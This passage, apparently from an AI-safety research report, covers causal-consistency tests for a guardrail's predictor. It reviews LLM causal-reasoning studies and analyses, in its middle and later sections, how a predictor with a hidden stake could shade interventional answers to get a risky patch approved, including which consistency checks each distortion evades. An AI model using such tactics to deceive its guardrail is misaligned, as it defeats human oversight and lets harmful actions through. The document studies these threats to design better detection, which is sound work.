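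3. Compare the two sets of results with chi-squared tests, which measure whether counts differ by more than chance would explain.
4. Skip tests with too few samples, and correct for the number of tests.

| Rule | Comparisons | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping an observation | 3,378 | 3.85% |
| Swapping an action for an observation | 5,065 | 5.96% |
| Dropping an action | 5,169 | 6.25% |
| All | 13,612 | 5.55% |

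The rules are theorems, so unless the program has a bug, every failure is a false alarm. Panayiotou and colleagues attribute most of the failures to sampling noise. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper reports 755 failed comparisons but only 570 failed chi-squared tests, even though each failed comparison should contain at least one failed test.

The examiner can adapt this check to a predictor by describing a generated world in words and asking for both sides of each equation. Repeated answers then replace samples, and they are far less precise. With 50,000 samples, an estimate of a probability near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.002. If the predictor's answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, the examiner would need about 600 repeats to match that.

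The questions should also avoid conditions that never occur. Panayiotou and colleagues generated datasets of 10,000 samples from worlds with three to five variables, and only about 6% of the datasets contained every possible combination of values. By default, their program therefore takes the values in its questions from a large simulated dataset.

Before querying the predictor, the examiner can run the whole test on simulated answers. Adding noise of the expected size to a world's correct probabilities simulates a predictor whose only errors are noise, and shows how often the test raises a false alarm. Lowering some of the interventional answers by 0.075 then shows how often the test detects a gap of that size.

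## How causally consistent are current models?

Most tests of causal reasoning compare a language model's answers with the truth, not with each other. CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, is typical. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* that it supplies the base rates and the strength of every causal link, so each question has one correct number. A model that answers every question correctly must also be consistent, but when a model gets answers wrong, its score doesn't show whether those answers contradict each other.

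### Direct measurement of the residual

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured causal residuals in seven current language models, using almost the same procedure as the five steps for the patch. One item describes 500 batteries that technicians charged slowly or fast. A table shows how many batteries from each of two production lines kept more than 80% of their capacity. The prompt tells the model to assume that the production line is the only common cause of charging method and battery capacity.

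In separate calls, the model gives the share of batteries from each line, the success rate for each combination of line and charging method, and the success rate if someone slowly charges a random battery from any line. The last answer should be 0.526. The rate is higher, at 0.598, among batteries that the technicians chose to charge slowly, because they used slow charging mostly on the newer line, whose batteries hold up better.

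Five such tables, with two charging methods or other treatments each, gave ten residuals per model and 70 in all. Of these, 68 were no larger than 0.01 in log-odds, which is about a quarter of a percentage point for a probability near 50%. The other two came from the same table:

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro, slow charging | GLM 5.3, fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interventional answer | 0.6735 | 0.375 |
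| Value computed from the model's observational answers | 0.605 | 0.275 |
| Causal residual | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Success rate among batteries that technicians charged this way | 0.6735 | 0.375 |

Both models answered an interventional question with the observational rate. Their other answers about this table were all correct or nearly correct, including the interventional answer for the other charging method.

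This is an easy test of agreement because the prompt contains the graph and all the numbers, so a model that reasons before it answers can do the adjustment itself. The results show that these models usually apply the adjustment formula. They are much weaker evidence about questions where a model has to supply its own probabilities.

The sample is also small. A model that got a quarter of such questions wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. An examiner would need about 300 clean residuals in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

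### Do the observational answers fit one causal network?

Dettki, Wu and Rehder tested agreement by asking more than 20 language models eleven questions about a system in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. The prompt describes what causes what but gives no probabilities, so the questions have no correct numerical answers. The questions come from an earlier experiment with 48 undergraduates, which allows a comparison with people.

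For each language model, they looked for a small causal network that reproduces its answers. The network has a background rate b, at which the effect occurs without either cause, and a strength m for each cause:

P(effect | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent. For example, if the background rate is 0.05 and the strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, the effect has probability 0.81 when only the stronger cause is present and 0.905 when both are. The researchers fit the network to ten of the answers and use it to predict the eleventh. If the predictions are accurate, the answers could all have come from one causal model.

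Current models are usually causally consistent. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain. The median language model scored 0.933 when it answered immediately and 0.941 when it reasoned in writing first, compared with 0.937 for the undergraduates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest score among models that answered immediately, at 0.277. Written reasoning raised the lowest score to 0.692, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.99.

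An R² of 0.94 still leaves room for sizeable disagreements. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical prediction error is about 0.07, roughly the size of the gap the examiner was looking for in the patch example. The score can also hide a systematic mistake. Since the two causes are independent, learning that one is present should not change the probability of the other unless the effect is also known. People regularly break this rule, yet their answers fit a causal network about as well as the median language model's.

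Most of the newer language models obey the rule. An earlier comparison, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), found that all four of the models tested broke it to some extent. Language models also tend to do better than people at "explaining away", which means judging one cause less likely after learning that the effect occurred and the other cause was present. Dettki found this pattern in 27 of 30 models, and in 24 of them it was stronger than in people.

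All eleven questions are observational, so these studies don't measure a causal residual. But the fitted network also implies interventional answers. For example, observing the effect should make both causes more likely, while intervening to produce it should leave their probabilities unchanged. Adding interventional questions would make the method a causal test that doesn't require knowing the true probabilities.

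Dettki and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences in the prompt made the answers fit less well, especially when random strings replaced the variables' names. Part of a residual could therefore come from the irrelevant text. They also found that most language models allow less than people do for causes that the prompt doesn't mention. Such a model may fail to account for an unmentioned confounder and give the observational answer to an interventional question.

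### Checking a model's explanations and reversals

Haghighat and Janzing turned their check of Claude Opus 4.5's homelessness story into a score. The story starts with untreated schizophrenia and has four links. Besides the 0.05 for the weak link from eviction to losing contact with family, the model gave probabilities of 0.55, 0.8 and 0.2, so the whole chain has probability 0.0044 once the illness is present. The model put the general probability of long-term homelessness at 0.0005. The score compares the two:

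1 − log(0.0044) / log(0.0005) ≈ 0.29

The score would be 1 if the illness made the rest of the chain certain, and 0 if the chain, given the illness, were only as likely as long-term homelessness is in general.

Probabilities can score low even when they are consistent with each other, as these five are. They conflict with the explanation, because the prompt asked for a chain in which each event is a likely result of its causes. The explanation also contradicted itself, since its list of arrows left out the weak link shown in its diagram. Haghighat and Janzing picked this example because it was instructive, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

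*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of agreement, called double counterfactual consistency. A language model answers a question, changes one of the premises and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. In the patch example, the model might count the outages in the company's records, add 100 strained systems and recount, then remove them and count again.

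Researchers tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on school mathematics, short Python programs and competition mathematics. On school mathematics, most models were correct more often than consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers. The pattern was generally reversed on the programs, and both rates were low on competition mathematics.

In further experiments, the models tried again until their first and third answers matched. This took 3.97 attempts on average, so about three out of four attempts ended in disagreement. Some of these disagreements may be trivial, because the comparison uses text strings and can treat two ways of writing the same number as different answers. Others are real mistakes, such as Phi-4 failing to reverse its own change correctly.

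The test is also easy to pass for the wrong reasons. The model writes all three answers in a single run, so the first is in its context when it produces the third. Lin and colleagues warn that a model trained on this test could learn to repeat its earlier answer, and they suggest using separate runs where this matters. A model that ignored the change would also pass. Both of the compared answers concern the unchanged situation, so the test never compares an observational answer with an interventional one.

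Agreement also doesn't reliably indicate a correct answer. Discarding inconsistent attempts usually improved accuracy on modified school mathematics problems. On modified programs, it improved accuracy for the Llama models but reduced it for some of the others.

### When observation and intervention point in opposite directions

Other studies test only correctness, but some of them show how a causal residual could arise. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on artificial worlds, then tested them on 50 worlds where raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes high X go together with low Y. The model receives four records from each world and predicts Y for several values to which X might be set.

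Three models with 25.7 million parameters had the same training except for the type of record that came with each question. This table shows how many of the 50 worlds each model got right:

| Records shown to the model | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

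The four errors in the last row are no more than noise in the records would produce by chance. Even a perfect reader of those records would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds.

The 29 errors in the top row may not indicate a fault. Four observations can't reveal a hidden confounder, and Xun deliberately selected worlds where the correlation has the wrong sign. A sensible prior that correlations and effects have the same sign in most worlds would lead to many of the same errors.

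When Xun removed the observations from the mixed records in this model's prompts, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. When Xun kept the observations and doubled the number of interventional records, it was right in only four of eight. Although these samples are small, they suggest that the model could use the interventional evidence but gave it too little weight when observations were also present.

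More interventional training data did not fix this. Xun raised the share of interventional data in training from zero to 100% while giving the models only observations at test time. The predicted effects more than doubled in size, but their direction was right no more often. The problem also persisted in models with 0.93 billion parameters, where the mixed-record model predicted the wrong direction in 31.8% of worlds, compared with 6% for the model given only interventions.

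Current commercial models are far larger, but they also have trouble with misleading correlations. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to 15 experiments to find out why a simulated production system was failing and recommend a fix. An agent succeeded if its fix achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its account of the causes was mostly right. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

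In one type of case, the correlation in the records points away from the change the system needs. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56% of these cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38%. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had residuals of almost zero on Potash's tables, so applying the adjustment formula to a stated graph is evidently much easier than working out what causes what.

The strongest agents in ACED often tested the right controls but missed the right dose or combination, so many of the failures have little to do with confusing observation and intervention. When Chen and colleagues asked simpler questions that named the causal relationship of interest, Claude Opus 5.5 got 98% right and GPT-6 Astra only 62% in the same set-up, although GPT-6 Astra did better on repairs. A single score for "causal reasoning" is therefore a poor guide to the size of a model's residual.

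The purpose of a question can also matter. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an experiment that gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, the same statistical relationship in two settings, one asking for academic scrutiny and the other for practical recommendations. Over 480 trials, the models were much less careful about the limits of causal conclusions when asked for practical advice. The experiment did not measure probabilities, but it suggests that slips could be more common when a question sounds like a request for advice. An examiner should therefore use the same kind of wording as the guardrail.

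Models can also misjudge an effect when the data are simple. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models lists of health cases and asked how strongly a possible cause affects the outcome. The ratings should follow the difference between the outcome's frequency with and without the cause, but they varied widely between models.

### Networks that output causal effects

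Do-PFN belongs to a family called prior-data fitted networks, which all train on synthetic datasets. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, compare it with two other causal networks and with TabPFN, which was built for ordinary prediction:

| Network | What its main output describes |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | The outcome or the treatment, given the other variables |
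| Do-PFN | The outcome under an intervention |
| CausalPFN | The average outcome under each treatment, for cases with given characteristics |
| CausalFM | The difference that the treatment makes to the outcome |

None of the three causal networks predicts both the outcome and who receives the treatment, so none can provide a full set of observational answers. Averaging CausalPFN's answers over the cases in the dataset gives the overall effect, but this calculation is already the adjustment formula, so checking the result against that formula would compare a number with itself. An examiner could take the observational answers from TabPFN or the dataset, but any mismatch would then be between two sources, not within one predictor.

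More is known about these networks' errors. Melnychuk and colleagues measured the confounding in the networks' synthetic training data as the true effect minus the observed difference, with the outcome rescaled to a standard range. For the patch, the value before rescaling is 0.15 − 0.27 = −0.12. They drew 512 datasets for each of several networks, and the values clustered tightly around zero.

A network trained on few datasets with strong confounding may underestimate the confounding in a new dataset. Its answer for installing the patch would then shift from 0.275 towards the observational 0.35. This bias can shrink very slowly as the dataset grows, or not at all. It can't be calculated exactly for these networks. Melnychuk and colleagues think that CausalPFN and CausalFM may already avoid some of it because they are trained on causal datasets.

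Their remedy gives extra weight to the network's errors on cases where the treatment was unlikely. Suppose a network estimates the outage rate of calm, patched systems as 0.25 instead of 0.15 and gets the rate for strained, patched systems right. The adjustment formula then gives 0.325. Only one in five calm systems has the patch, so each of the 100 that do counts five times in the correction. The network's predictions for them are 0.10 too high on average, so the correction is −(100 × 5 × 0.10) / 1,000 = −0.05, which brings the answer back to 0.275. The correction requires each system's probability of having the patch, which the causal networks don't provide, so Melnychuk and colleagues use TabPFN in their experiments.

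Other methods learn one explicit causal model from data and simulate the intervention in it, so their two kinds of answer should largely agree even when both are wrong. Panayiotou and colleagues tested four such methods on their generated worlds, with 2,500 questions per method in each setting. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effects:

| Method | Linear mechanisms, 1,000 samples | Neural-network mechanisms, 1,000 samples | Neural-network mechanisms, 50 samples |
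|---|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.153 | 0.027 | 0.078 |
| NCM | 0.462 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| CausalNF | 0.463 | 0.016 | 0.036 |

DCM has the lowest average error in the linear worlds and the highest in the other worlds. One of its squared errors in the linear worlds was almost 34. For scale, a squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 in the outcome's own units. VACA returned no usable answer for 53.4% of the questions about the linear worlds.

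### How large is baseline inconsistency?

When a prompt supplies the graph and the numbers, the best current estimate is that the residual is almost always close to zero, with an occasional jump of 0.07 to 0.10. The earlier calculation of how many repeats an examiner needs instead assumed steady, bell-shaped noise. If the model makes such an error in 3% of its repeated answers, their average hardly changes.

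The evidence also suggests that honest errors tend toward the observational answer. DeepSeek and GLM mistakenly gave that answer, Xun's small models inferred the direction of an effect from the correlation, and the training data of causal networks could pull their answers the same way. For the patch, such an error gives 0.35 instead of 0.275, which overstates the harm. A predictor whose goal was to get the patch installed would understate the harm instead.

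However, confusing the two questions can shift the residual in the same direction as deliberately understating the harm. If engineers had patched 80% of the calm systems and 20% of the strained ones, the interventional answer would still be 0.275, but the outage rate among patched systems would be 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20. A predictor that confused the two questions would return 0.20 and have a residual of −0.075, the same as one that deliberately understated the harm by that amount. The examiner should therefore check whether the direct answer equals the predictor's own observational answer for the same event before interpreting a residual.

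A guardrail judging real-world actions will rarely receive a table of counts, so its predictor will usually have to estimate every probability itself. None of these studies measures the causal residual under those conditions. The nearest figures come from Potash's non-causal items, in which models had to infer a hidden fact from the text. The average disagreement in log-odds ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The gap between 0.20 and 0.275 is 0.42 in log-odds, which would clearly exceed GPT-6.1 Sol's average disagreement but would be hard to distinguish from Claude Haiku 5.5's.

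A causal residual on such questions could well be larger, because changing "finds" to "makes sure" adds error, as does any uncertainty about the graph. The Scientist AI predictor could also differ from all seven models, since its training is meant to penalise inconsistent probabilities. Its baseline would have to be measured on the predictor itself, using questions about real events whose outcomes it has no plausible reason to favour.

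## How could a predictor with a stake in the outcome shade its answers?

A predictor's answers affect the world only through the decisions people and programs base on them. In the Scientist AI design, the guardrail makes many of those decisions, so a predictor that favours an outcome has to shade the numbers the guardrail uses.

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases a proposed answer with the probability of harm if it abstains. Both probabilities are interventional answers.

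difference = logit P(harm | do(release)) − logit P(harm | do(abstain))

Here logit p is the log-odds of p. The guardrail counts a negative difference as zero and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold α. Both probabilities come from the predictor.

The same rule can judge an agent's proposed action. For the patch, "release" becomes installing it on every system, and "abstain" becomes leaving every system without it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, which means roughly a doubling of the odds of an outage. The honest answers are 0.275 and 0.125, with log-odds of −0.97 and −1.95. The difference is 0.98, so the guardrail blocks the patch. (The guardrail in the first section allowed increases in probability of up to 0.20, so it would have let the patch through.)

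This rule has two limitations even with an honest predictor. It assumes that abstaining is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the probability of some harm is 0.1%, and the guardrail approves ten actions that each add 0.6 to the log-odds of that harm. If the increases add together, the probability rises to about 29%. The design therefore needs a limit on the total increase over the deployment.

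### Four ways to get the patch approved

Now suppose that the predictor's answers favour installing the patch. They have to bring the difference down from 0.98 to below 0.7.

The simplest way is to understate the patch's risk by reporting P(H=1 | do(A=1)) as 0.20 instead of 0.275. The difference falls to 0.56, and the guardrail approves the patch. As before, 0.20 breaks no rule of probability and lies within the graph-free bounds, but it leaves a causal residual of −0.075.

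The predictor can also exaggerate the risk of doing nothing. If it raises P(H=1 | do(A=0)) from 0.125 to 0.16 and reports the patch's own risk honestly, the difference is 0.69 and the patch passes. The residual is only 0.035 and appears in the answer about leaving the patch off, so an examiner who tests only the forecast for the proposed action will miss it.

A predictor can distort its answers more thoroughly by changing a mechanism and recomputing everything that depends on it. Suppose, as in the earlier tampered model, it puts the outage rate of strained, patched systems at 0.25 instead of 0.40. The direct answer and the formula's result are then both 0.20, the guardrail approves the patch, and every consistency check passes. But the outage probability for a system found with the patch becomes 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.23 instead of 0.35. That implies 115 outages among the 500 patched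 systems, but the company recorded 175.

Finally, the predictor can keep all its observational answers honest, report 0.20 and dispute the graph. It might claim that the patch clashes with an old disk controller, that engineers have mostly patched machines with that controller, and that the patch would protect most of the others. The controller would then be a hidden confounder, so the observational answers would no longer determine the interventional one, and the test would have no calculated value to compare with the 0.20.

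| Distortion | Difference in log-odds | Probability rules and graph-free bounds | Causal residual | Existing records | Outages if the company then patches all 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understate the risk with the patch | 0.56 | Pass | −0.075 | Agree | 275, against a forecast of 200 |
| Exaggerate the risk without it | 0.69 | Pass | 0.035 | Agree | 275, as forecast |
| Change a mechanism and recompute | 0.56 | Pass | 0 | Contradict the predictor | 275, against a forecast of 200 |
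| Claim a hidden confounder | 0.56 | Pass | −0.075 on a graph fixed beforehand, undefined on the predictor's own | Agree | 275, against a forecast of 200 |

A predictor can make the first two distortions harder to see by combining them. If it reports 0.245 with the patch and 0.14 without it, the difference in log-odds is 0.69, but the two residuals are only −0.03 and 0.015. The examiner can counter this by calculating a residual for the log-odds difference, which is the quantity the guardrail uses. The observational answers imply a difference of 0.98, and the predictor has to report one below 0.7. As long as its observational answers stay honest and the graph is fixed, those two differences must be at least 0.28 apart, however the predictor splits the distortion between its answers with and without the patch.

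The closer the decision, therefore, the smaller the distortion needed. With a threshold of 0.95, a shift of 0.03 in log-odds would get the patch approved, and an examiner could hardly tell that shift from noise. Shading is easiest when the decision is close, although a wrong approval then also exceeds the limit by the least.

The claim of a hidden confounder is the hardest to refute, because it might be true. The company could settle it by patching 400 systems chosen at random. It should then see about 110 outages if the honest forecast is right, and about 80 if the predictor's forecast is. But nobody should run an experiment like this when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

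Other records can limit such a claim. With the randomly assigned reminder from the earlier example, P(H=1 | do(A=1)) must be at least 0.2025, whatever hidden causes the patch and outages share. That rules out 0.20 but not 0.21, which would also get the patch approved. Records of memory leaks are more useful, because the front-door formula gives 0.275 even if the controller exists. The predictor would then also have to dispute another part of the graph, for example by claiming that the patch affects outages in ways that don't involve leaks.

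The examiner can also settle the graph before anyone proposes the patch, or ask the predictor about the graph without mentioning the proposal. It is suspicious if the predictor adds a confounder only when the guardrail is about to block something. But an honest predictor may revise its graph because of new evidence, so a late revision doesn't prove distortion.

### From answers nobody can score to answers that data can score

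A predictor can shade its interventional answer freely if there is no causal test. The test forces it to leave a residual, dispute the graph or change its observational answers too. Changing the observational answers puts the distortion into claims about systems that the company has already observed, rather than only into a forecast that nobody can check in advance.

In a decision market, experts bet on what would happen under each available action, and a decision maker then picks the action with the best forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who has to hire one of two developers. The market puts the chance of finishing on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires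 A. The expert therefore profits by claiming that B is incompetent and pushing B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A. The false forecast for B is never scored, because B was not hired.

This expert cares who gets the job only because of the payment, so the incentive comes from ordinary scoring alone. Othman and Sandholm, who first formalised the problem in 2010, also showed that a forecaster may steer a decision maker towards the action whose outcome is easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts their example. One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25, and the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast. The forecaster's score is minus the squared error. Honest forecasts lead the decision maker to take the first action,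 which gives the forecaster an expected score of −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first action, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.19. The forecast for the chosen action is correct, so the record shows no sign of the false report.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if the decision maker always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule can make honesty about the other actions strictly the best policy. Chen and colleagues show that fixing this in a market requires every action to have some chance of being taken, and the score to grow as that chance shrinks. In their simplest version, the market divides the score by the probability of taking the action. A guardrail that followed this rule might let through one in twenty of the actions it would otherwise block, and count each of those outcomes twenty times. This could be acceptable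 for software patches, but not for actions that might kill people.

Which of the predictor's answers goes unscored depends on whether the guardrail allows the proposed action. If the predictor exaggerates the patch's risk, the guardrail blocks the patch and nobody finds out that the answer was wrong. If it understates the risk, the company installs the patch and eventually counts 275 outages instead of 200, which exposes the distortion only after the harm. If it exaggerates the risk of doing nothing, that false answer leads the company to install the patch, so nobody observes what would have happened without it. The company sees exactly the 275 outages that the predictor forecast with the patch. The causal test adds the most in this last case, because the company's records on unpatched systems can contradict an answer that later events never will.

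*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes another way to avoid random decisions, in which the decision maker asks for forecasts of a proxy and uses them to choose an action. The observational answers play a similar part in the causal test. They are useful because people can score them and the graph links them to the forecast that matters.

Where no records exist, a predictor can easily distort its answers. Even in the patch example, some observational answers are safer to change than others. Suppose the predictor lowers the outage rate of calm, patched systems from 0.15 to 0.045 and leaves the rate for strained ones alone. The direct answer and the formula both give 0.2225, and the patch just passes. The rate among all patched systems falls only from 0.35 to about 0.33, which the company could easily put down to chance. The records clearly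 contradict the predictor only if the company looks at calm, patched systems separately, where 15 of 100 had outages and the predictor implies four or five. If engineers had patched only four calm systems, the records couldn't distinguish the two rates.

Shading would be hardest to detect for an action that nobody has tried, because there are no records to check the answer against. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring every future variable to share its mechanism with some past variable. A predictor that understated the risk of a new patch would then have to understate the risk of similar old patches, for which there are records. How much this helps depends on which old cases the predictor treats as similar, and it could shade that judgement too.

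### Who writes the answer key?

A predictor that changes a mechanism and recomputes everything has, in effect, written the answer key for its own test. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies this problem for language models that give paid advice. Advice should influence the decision, but an adviser shouldn't be able to influence the label that determines its own pay. Let γ be the amount by which honest advice out-earns the best dishonest advice when the label is fully independent. Let D be the most that the adviser can gain from the decision itself, L the sensitivity of the payment to the label, and ε the most by which the adviser can change the probability of any set of labels. Honesty is then still the best policy if

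γ > D + 2Lε

Raising all payments increases γ and L together but leaves D unchanged. Large enough payments can therefore outweigh a limited stake in the decision, but they can't offset too much control over the label.

In the causal test, the examiner computes the label from the predictor's observational answers, so the predictor controls it completely. The examiner can reduce that control by using recorded rates wherever they exist. With the recorded 0.40 in place of the predictor's 0.25, the formula gives 0.275 again and the residual of −0.075 returns. The test is no longer purely one of self-consistency, since an honest predictor could disagree with the records for good reasons. But the predictor can't make the gap disappear by adjusting its own answers.

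Paying a predictor to be honest is also difficult when the predictor cares about the decision its forecast will inform. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise, and a weather forecaster who gets a kickback from the hall. Boutilier's solution is a payment that offsets the kickback, so that the forecaster's total reward again favours the truth. But the mayor has to know how large the kickback is. A mayor with only a rough idea of its size can limit the forecaster's incentive to lie but can't generally remove it. An examiner who suspects that a neural network has a hidden goal knows far less about the network's stake than the mayor knows about the forecaster's.

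Another remedy, which Boeken and colleagues analyse, is to give the forecaster a reward equal to the decision maker's gain. The forecaster then has an incentive to get the best action chosen, but this is a stake in the outcome, which the Scientist AI design forbids. Even rewarding accuracy after deployment is risky. Bengio (2025) warns in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a predictor trained to reduce its future errors would have an incentive to influence engineers into giving it more computing power. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The Scientist AI design keeps the training data fixed to avoid that incentive.

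### Does a harmful distortion have to be coordinated?

A predictor could acquire a stake in the outcome by accident, even if nothing rewards it for having one. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely to cause serious harm, because the predictor would need to make many errors that all serve the same goal.

Bengio illustrates the idea with Go. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and winning takes about a hundred such moves. A player who moves at random then wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The 2026 paper applies similar arithmetic to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 healthy users to cause them all severe harm. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

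The paper's theorem doesn't assume independence. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. It then groups predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and shows that at every stage of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are actually small.

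The argument for a small R is that most errors have nothing to do with any particular harm, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations work together. That argument is much weaker if errors have a common source. Suppose that one predictor in a hundred generally tends to underrate the risks of emotional conversations. Such a predictor could make all 10,000 errors at once, and the fraction of predictors that do so would be closer to 0.01 than to 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely with little increase in training loss.

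The patch shows how cheap coordination can be. Changing the outage rate of strained, patched systems from 0.40 to 0.25 shifts the overall outage probability in four different situations:

| Situation | Honest answer | Distorted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 0.215 | 0.155 |
| An engineer patches every system | 0.275 | 0.20 |
| A load test strains every system | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.25 |

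If a predictor computes its answers from a causal model, a single wrong number in that model can produce what an examiner sees as a coordinated pattern of distortion across many answers. A network that answers each question separately might need many separate errors to produce the same pattern, so the causal test makes distortion harder for it. The test gives less protection against predictors that are better at keeping their answers consistent.

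Bengio and colleagues also restrict the argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover harms that a single modest error can cause. Moving one answer from 0.275 to just under 0.224 is enough to get the patch approved. An agent that needs approval for one decisive action might likewise need only one false forecast.

The case for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it has no direct reason to favour dangerous ones. A discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objects that the model that best predicts the data may well be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects), because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Training would then favour it for its accuracy, even though nobody rewarded its goal. A commenter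 replies that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations and extrapolating, rather than by confining an existing agent and asking it for forecasts.

That reply explains why the goal would receive no reward, but not why training would remove it. Bengio and colleagues expect the training loss to penalise a predictor that shades its answers. But the penalty could be tiny if the predictor is accurate almost everywhere and shades only a few forecasts about untried actions. The researchers accept that training could make dangerous predictors more common by favouring ordinary features such as capability, but they expect this effect to be too small to offset how rare such predictors are to begin with.

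Nobody can currently calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would be less conclusive support for it, since a search can miss a predictor that distorts only the answers nobody checked.

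## Is causal inconsistency a more sensitive sign of hidden goals than probabilistic inconsistency?

A test's sensitivity is the share of distorting predictors it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest predictors it does not flag. An examiner can always catch more distorting predictors by accepting more false alarms, where the test flags an honest one, so a fair comparison measures the sensitivity of both tests at the same false-alarm rate.

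On that measure, neither kind of check is always better. If a predictor biases only one answer, ordinary probability checks work at least as well as the causal residual. The causal residual works better when the predictor has adjusted related answers to match, but it also flags some honest predictors that the probability checks would not.

### Detection in the patch example

Suppose each answer has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the predictor lowers P(H=1 | do(A=1)) by 0.075, from 0.275 to 0.20. The causal residual has a standard deviation of 0.0625, as calculated earlier, so lowering the answer shifts the residual by 0.075 / 0.0625 = 1.2 standard deviations.

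The simplest probability check adds the predictor's probabilities of an outage and of no outage if someone installs the patch. The sum should be 1, and its standard deviation is √2 × 0.05, or about 0.071. If the predictor lowers only the first probability, the sum falls to 0.925, which is 1.06 standard deviations below 1. If it also raises the probability of no outage from 0.725 to 0.80, the sum stays at 1.

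Even when the predictor shades only one answer, the causal check looks slightly more sensitive than the sum, but it uses four answers and the sum uses two. If the examiner asks each question in the sum twice, the sum also uses four answers, and its shift becomes 1.5 standard deviations. With the same number of answers, the sum is therefore more sensitive to this kind of shading.

Another probability check applies the law of total probability after the intervention. The predictor's direct answer must equal the average of its answers for intervening to patch a calm system and a strained one, weighted by the probabilities it gives to calm and strain after patching. This check needs no graph because every answer is about the same intervention. Its noise is the same as in the causal residual.

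The table shows how often each check would catch the shading if the examiner uses 24 answers per check and divides them among the questions in the best way. The alarm threshold is set so that an honest predictor whose only errors are noise triggers it 2% of the time.

| Answers that the predictor shades | Outage and no outage add up to 1 | Total probability after patching | Causal residual |
|---|---|---|---|
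| Only the direct answer | 95% | 89% | 89% |
| The direct answer and the probability of no outage | 2% | 89% | 89% |
| All answers about outages after someone patches | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| The observational outage rates as well | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The third row is the main argument for causal checks. For example, the earlier rates of 0.10 and 0.30 for calm and strained systems that someone patches fit the direct answer of 0.20, so both probability checks pass. Only the causal graph links those rates to the honest rates for systems found with the patch.

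A predictor with a stake in the outcome also has a reason to skew its answers this way. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on forecasts that affect their own outcomes, points out that a predictor can influence which action people take by misreporting certain predictions. For a guardrail, those predictions are the interventional answers, so the predictor gains nothing directly by skewing the observational ones.

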